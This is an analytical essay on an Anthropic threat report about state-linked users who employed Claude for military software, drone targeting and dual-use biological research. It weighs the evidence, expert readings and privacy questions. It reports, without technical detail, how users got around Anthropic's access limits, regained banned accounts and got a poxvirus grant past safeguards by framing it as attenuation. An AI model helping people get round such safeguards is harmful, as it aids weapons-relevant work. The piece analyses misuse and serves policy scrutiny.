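A researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for suppressing air defences and for electronic warfare, which includes jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar. The software assessed radars, missile sites and command posts, and ranked them by which to attack first.

Partway through the project, the researcher changed the simulation's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. According to Anthropic, they included a command bunker, an early-warning radar, air defence batteries, major air bases and "a regional combatant command headquarters". (The last phrase normally describes an American headquarters, though Anthropic places all 12 targets in Taiwan.)

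The scenario is weak evidence that China's leaders intend to attack. A war over Taiwan is the one the PLA most needs to prepare for, so a Chinese researcher would probably choose it for a simulation even if the leaders had no plan to attack.

The case is better evidence about capability than the purchase requests, because Anthropic watched this researcher work through 12 versions of the software, whereas CSET could not tell whether anyone had built the products that PLA units asked for. But the software's advice would be no better than its data on Taiwan's defences, and nothing in Anthropic's account shows that a PLA unit ever used it. Anthropic also counted how often the researcher mentioned particular weapons, but rightly warns that these counts reflect the researcher's interests rather than the software's abilities.

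Anthropic linked the researcher to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, which does research and does not command combat units. The link could be a job, a contract or a joint project. The researcher had also connected the software to another AI model on an internal network, which Anthropic could not monitor and its ban would not affect.

### What users reveal and what they invent

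The technical contents of these records are usually better evidence than what users say about themselves. Engineers who want help with a fault have to describe it accurately to get useful advice, but they have less reason to be honest about who they are. The user who was designing the anti-torpedo weapon claimed to make equipment for the American defence industry, but was writing documents in Chinese to win approval from a Chinese arms manufacturer. Anthropic judged that the user was associated with a manufacturer hoping to supply the PLA's navy, though it could not identify the manufacturer.

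The Russian drone developers claimed to have received money from the defence ministry and two state-backed programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Anthropic thinks they were a small freelance team with ties to a regional university. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. The project is evidence of what the Russian military wants if the defence ministry did pay for the swarm, but much weaker evidence if the developers made up the funding to impress a client.

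They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. They trained the image-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine, and had progressed to simulation and tests on real electronics. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article, refers to "Anthropic's discovery of Russian drones designed to select human targets", which readers could easily take to mean that Russia already has such drones. The wreckage of the V2U is much better evidence of what Russia has fielded than this freelance project, which may never have flown a drone.

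Anthropic also describes hackers, apparently working for Russian intelligence, who stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. This is good evidence that Russia wants better machine vision, which the wreckage in Ukraine also suggests.

The user buying dual-use goods described themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Each request for a price or a supplier would have looked routine to a company that saw nothing else. But the user also asked Claude to write briefings for a director, and these described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Even with the briefings, Anthropic could not confirm that every customer was military or part of the Russian state.

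The last of the six users did much the same work as a Western intelligence analyst. The user claimed to lead a three-person team in China and was studying foreign microwave weapons that can disable swarms of drones. The team ranked its sources by credibility, used analytical methods borrowed from Western agencies, and listed developments to monitor over the next 12 months. Anthropic believes the briefings were for senior Communist Party, military or security officials. The research would be useful whether China wants to protect its own drone swarms from such weapons or to copy them.

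### Five biological research projects

The biological cases involve working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The scientists had bypassed the company's access limits. At least three of the five projects had state support, and a fourth was at a laboratory associated with a state. Anthropic did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries.

In May 2026 Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research materials, and Anthropic inferred from this that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

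In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu in mammals. The safeguards confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. Anthropic describes the research as a plan "in its very early phases", but also as evidence of active laboratory programmes, which is a stronger claim. The company thought the group probably had samples of the virus, but a laboratory can have samples long before it begins a planned experiment.

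The third case was another grant application, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The applicant had a stronger model, Opus 5, draft the whole document in about an hour. The safeguards allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the results could interest someone who wanted to strengthen one. The last two projects were computer studies of venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims, and the safeguards mostly did not stop Claude from helping. One of the two researchers asked Claude to describe certain materials vaguely in progress reports.

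In the Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic said it blocked all the malicious activity it identified. This is true of the accounts it banned, but in the last three cases Claude had already done much of the work. In the first case, the people providing access regained it within days of the ban.

### Why Anthropic does not assert harmful intent

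Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Their research is dual-use, and they may not know its purpose, just as many people in Biopreparat probably did not know the purpose of their work.

The company therefore considered the technical content together with its setting, asking whether the work involved a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, who was paying for it, where it would take place, and whether the user was hiding something. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. "But a military institution doing gain-of-function research is concerning," he added.

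The military institute's involvement raises the odds of a weapons purpose, but probably not by much. Armies have good reason to study diseases that could put their soldiers in hospital, and the US Army developed an experimental chikungunya vaccine in the 1980s. Gain-of-function work is harder to explain as protection for soldiers than an ordinary vaccine trial is, though civilian laboratories do it too.

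Hiding from Anthropic is even weaker evidence, because a scientist in a blocked country has to get around the access limits to use Claude for anything, including a harmless study of soil bacteria. The vague progress reports are a little more suspicious, but a researcher might also be vague to keep rivals, or an American company, from learning about unpublished work.

Anthropic argues that open talk of causing harm is often a sign of an amateur, while a sophisticated weapons developer would make the work look beneficial. This is plausible, but a genuine vaccine researcher's work would look beneficial too. Treating an innocent appearance as a warning sign would repeat the CIA's mistake in Iraq, where it took failed weapons searches as evidence of concealment.

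The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This finding is useful because it gives some idea of how common innocent use is, even at institutions Anthropic already distrusts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one of the 35 efforts belonged to a weapons programme, and that a reviewer looking for warning signs would flag 90% of weapons projects and 15% of harmless ones. On average, the reviewer would flag 0.9 weapons projects and 34 × 0.15 = 5.1 harmless ones. A flagged project would have a 0.9 / 6.0 = 15% chance of belonging to a weapons programme, which would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

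One reason for suspicion in the venom case was that "international compliance assessments" had already raised concerns about that kind of toxin research in the same place. Using this background information is sensible, but it risks double counting. If a government that had made such an assessment later cited Anthropic's case to support it, part of the evidence would be the government's own earlier suspicion.

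### What one company cannot see

Anthropic can observe only people who use its models, and only some of what they do. In the chikungunya case, the scientists' platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. No AI company can observe people who run an open-weight model locally, as some PLA units want to do. The most careful weapons programmes probably already run models locally, so the people in Anthropic's records may be less cautious than the ones who matter most.

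The cases also reflect what the company looked for and chose to publish. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. It has not said how many weapons cases it found in total, so the six don't show how common such work is or whether it is growing. The split between China, Russia and Yemen also doesn't show which countries use AI most for weapons, because an investigation into people who break a company's rules will miss governments that have permission to use its models or that use other models.

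Google has published less on biology than Anthropic. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which appeared two days before Anthropic's account, describes a single user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. The case seems to undercut Anthropic's statement that, to its knowledge, no company had yet published such evidence. By Anthropic's reasoning, such an open request suggests an amateur, so it is weak evidence about any state. Comparing Google's one case with Anthropic's five is also a poor way to judge which company's models attract more weapons developers, because the companies may search differently and disclose different amounts.

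Anthropic also has much at stake. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to Ortutay, and it wants AI companies to offer advanced biology tools only to users they have vetted. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) notes that Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors in the same document of trying to extract Claude's capabilities. Alarming cases from China could help the company argue for restrictions that would also hurt its rivals.

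However, many of the details are embarrassing for Anthropic. Its model helped write missile guidance software, and people the company had banned came back. A company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these details out, so they are more believable than Anthropic's general statements about disrupting misuse. Outsiders still cannot check the details because the original messages are not public.

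The records are also a poor guide to what the newest models can do for a weapons programme. Anthropic found no weapons or biological misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. It does not think the biological cases are evidence of an imminent threat from Claude, but it expects its models to have more influence on such research as they improve.

### How outside experts read the biological cases

Two former officials who read the document before its release were more alarmed than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, thought the cases supported the concern that bad actors were covertly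 using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. She warned that such people could "hide in plain sight" behind research that looks legitimate.

Weber's description goes beyond the published evidence, because Anthropic found state-supported scientists doing dual-use research and does not call any of them weapons developers. He seems to reason from what he already believes about the countries involved. He told Volz it was a "fact" that Russia, China and North Korea were still developing banned biological weapons, and he wants companies to deny those countries' researchers access to the most capable models. American intelligence agencies say only that such programmes probably exist. Someone as confident as Weber will naturally see these cases as part of a weapons programme, but the cases add little evidence that one exists.

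Monarez's reading is easier to defend if "bad actors" means people who might want a weapon. Anthropic's cases show that scientists doing potentially dangerous work want American models enough to break the rules to use them, but not that any of these scientists was trying to cause harm.

Nathan Paxton, a biosecurity specialist, draws a different conclusion in *Trump-Xi Summit*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative blog post from 24 September. He writes that using a biological tool "tells almost nothing about the user's intent." In his view, a state's intent comes from its wider strategy, such as its search for security or prestige, and can change with its goals. He adds that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so a state that could make them might not want them.

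This objection is strong against inferring a weapons programme from a few requests to Claude, but less convincing against considering tool use alongside other evidence. Anthropic considered where the scientists worked and who paid them as well as what they asked, and a government could add satellite photographs, purchase records and reports from spies. But even this evidence would mostly show what an institute was doing, and its scientists may know nothing of the leadership's strategy.

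Paxton worries that suspicion between the United States and China could be more dangerous than AI's current capabilities. He relies on Robert Jervis's work on how leaders interpret ambiguous signals. Leaders generally assume the worst, and their distrust in one area spreads to others. American politicians and company executives say AI might end humanity, and many also want to keep China from sharing its benefits. Chinese leaders might see this as a threat and suspect that the United States wants biological weapons too, which would be another form of the security dilemma.

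Weber's main recommendation is therefore close to what Paxton fears China would find threatening. Blocking Chinese scientists from the best models could slow a secret weapons programme, if there is one, but it would also slow vaccine research and could encourage officials in Beijing who favour a programme of their own. Paxton offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have reacted this way, so his argument is a warning about what could happen. Even so, the United States would lose little by explaining its restrictions to China more carefully.

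### Privacy and sharing with governments

Basu writes that leading AI companies "are becoming unlikely intelligence agencies in their own right." Like intelligence agencies, the companies collect information about foreign weapons work and share some of it with governments. But intelligence agencies have ministers or legislators who set their priorities and can investigate them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. He was talking about deciding which uses are safe, but the same is true of deciding whom to report to a government.

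To find weapons developers among their users, AI companies must also monitor many people who aren't developing weapons. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes a combination of automated systems and human reviewers, who use signals such as activity logs to detect misuse. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, Google's response to state-sponsored groups included disabling accounts after it detected misuse, by which time the users may already have got something of value. Anthropic wants companies to check which institutions users belong to and to keep enough data to detect misuse. Each measure would make the records more useful as intelligence, but would also give companies more private information about legitimate scientists.

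False suspicion could harm the scientists involved. One whose name reaches a foreign government might lose a visa or a research partner, and one who let slip details of state research to an American company could face worse trouble at home. Anthropic cites the risk of harm as a reason for not publicly identifying the researchers or their laboratories.

The company says it shared information with authorities "where appropriate". In the chikungunya case it told government authorities and the other affected AI companies what it had found, and in the naval case it gave intelligence to government authorities. It does not say which governments, or whether it gave them the users' names. A government that had the names could check them against journals, travel records and its own secret reports, so the same case may be much stronger evidence inside an agency than in public.

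Weapons developers can read Anthropic's account too. They now know that an American company may read their messages and pass them to a government, so the more careful ones will probably move to models they can run themselves. Others might stay and plant false information, as the FBI once did with Soviet intelligence.
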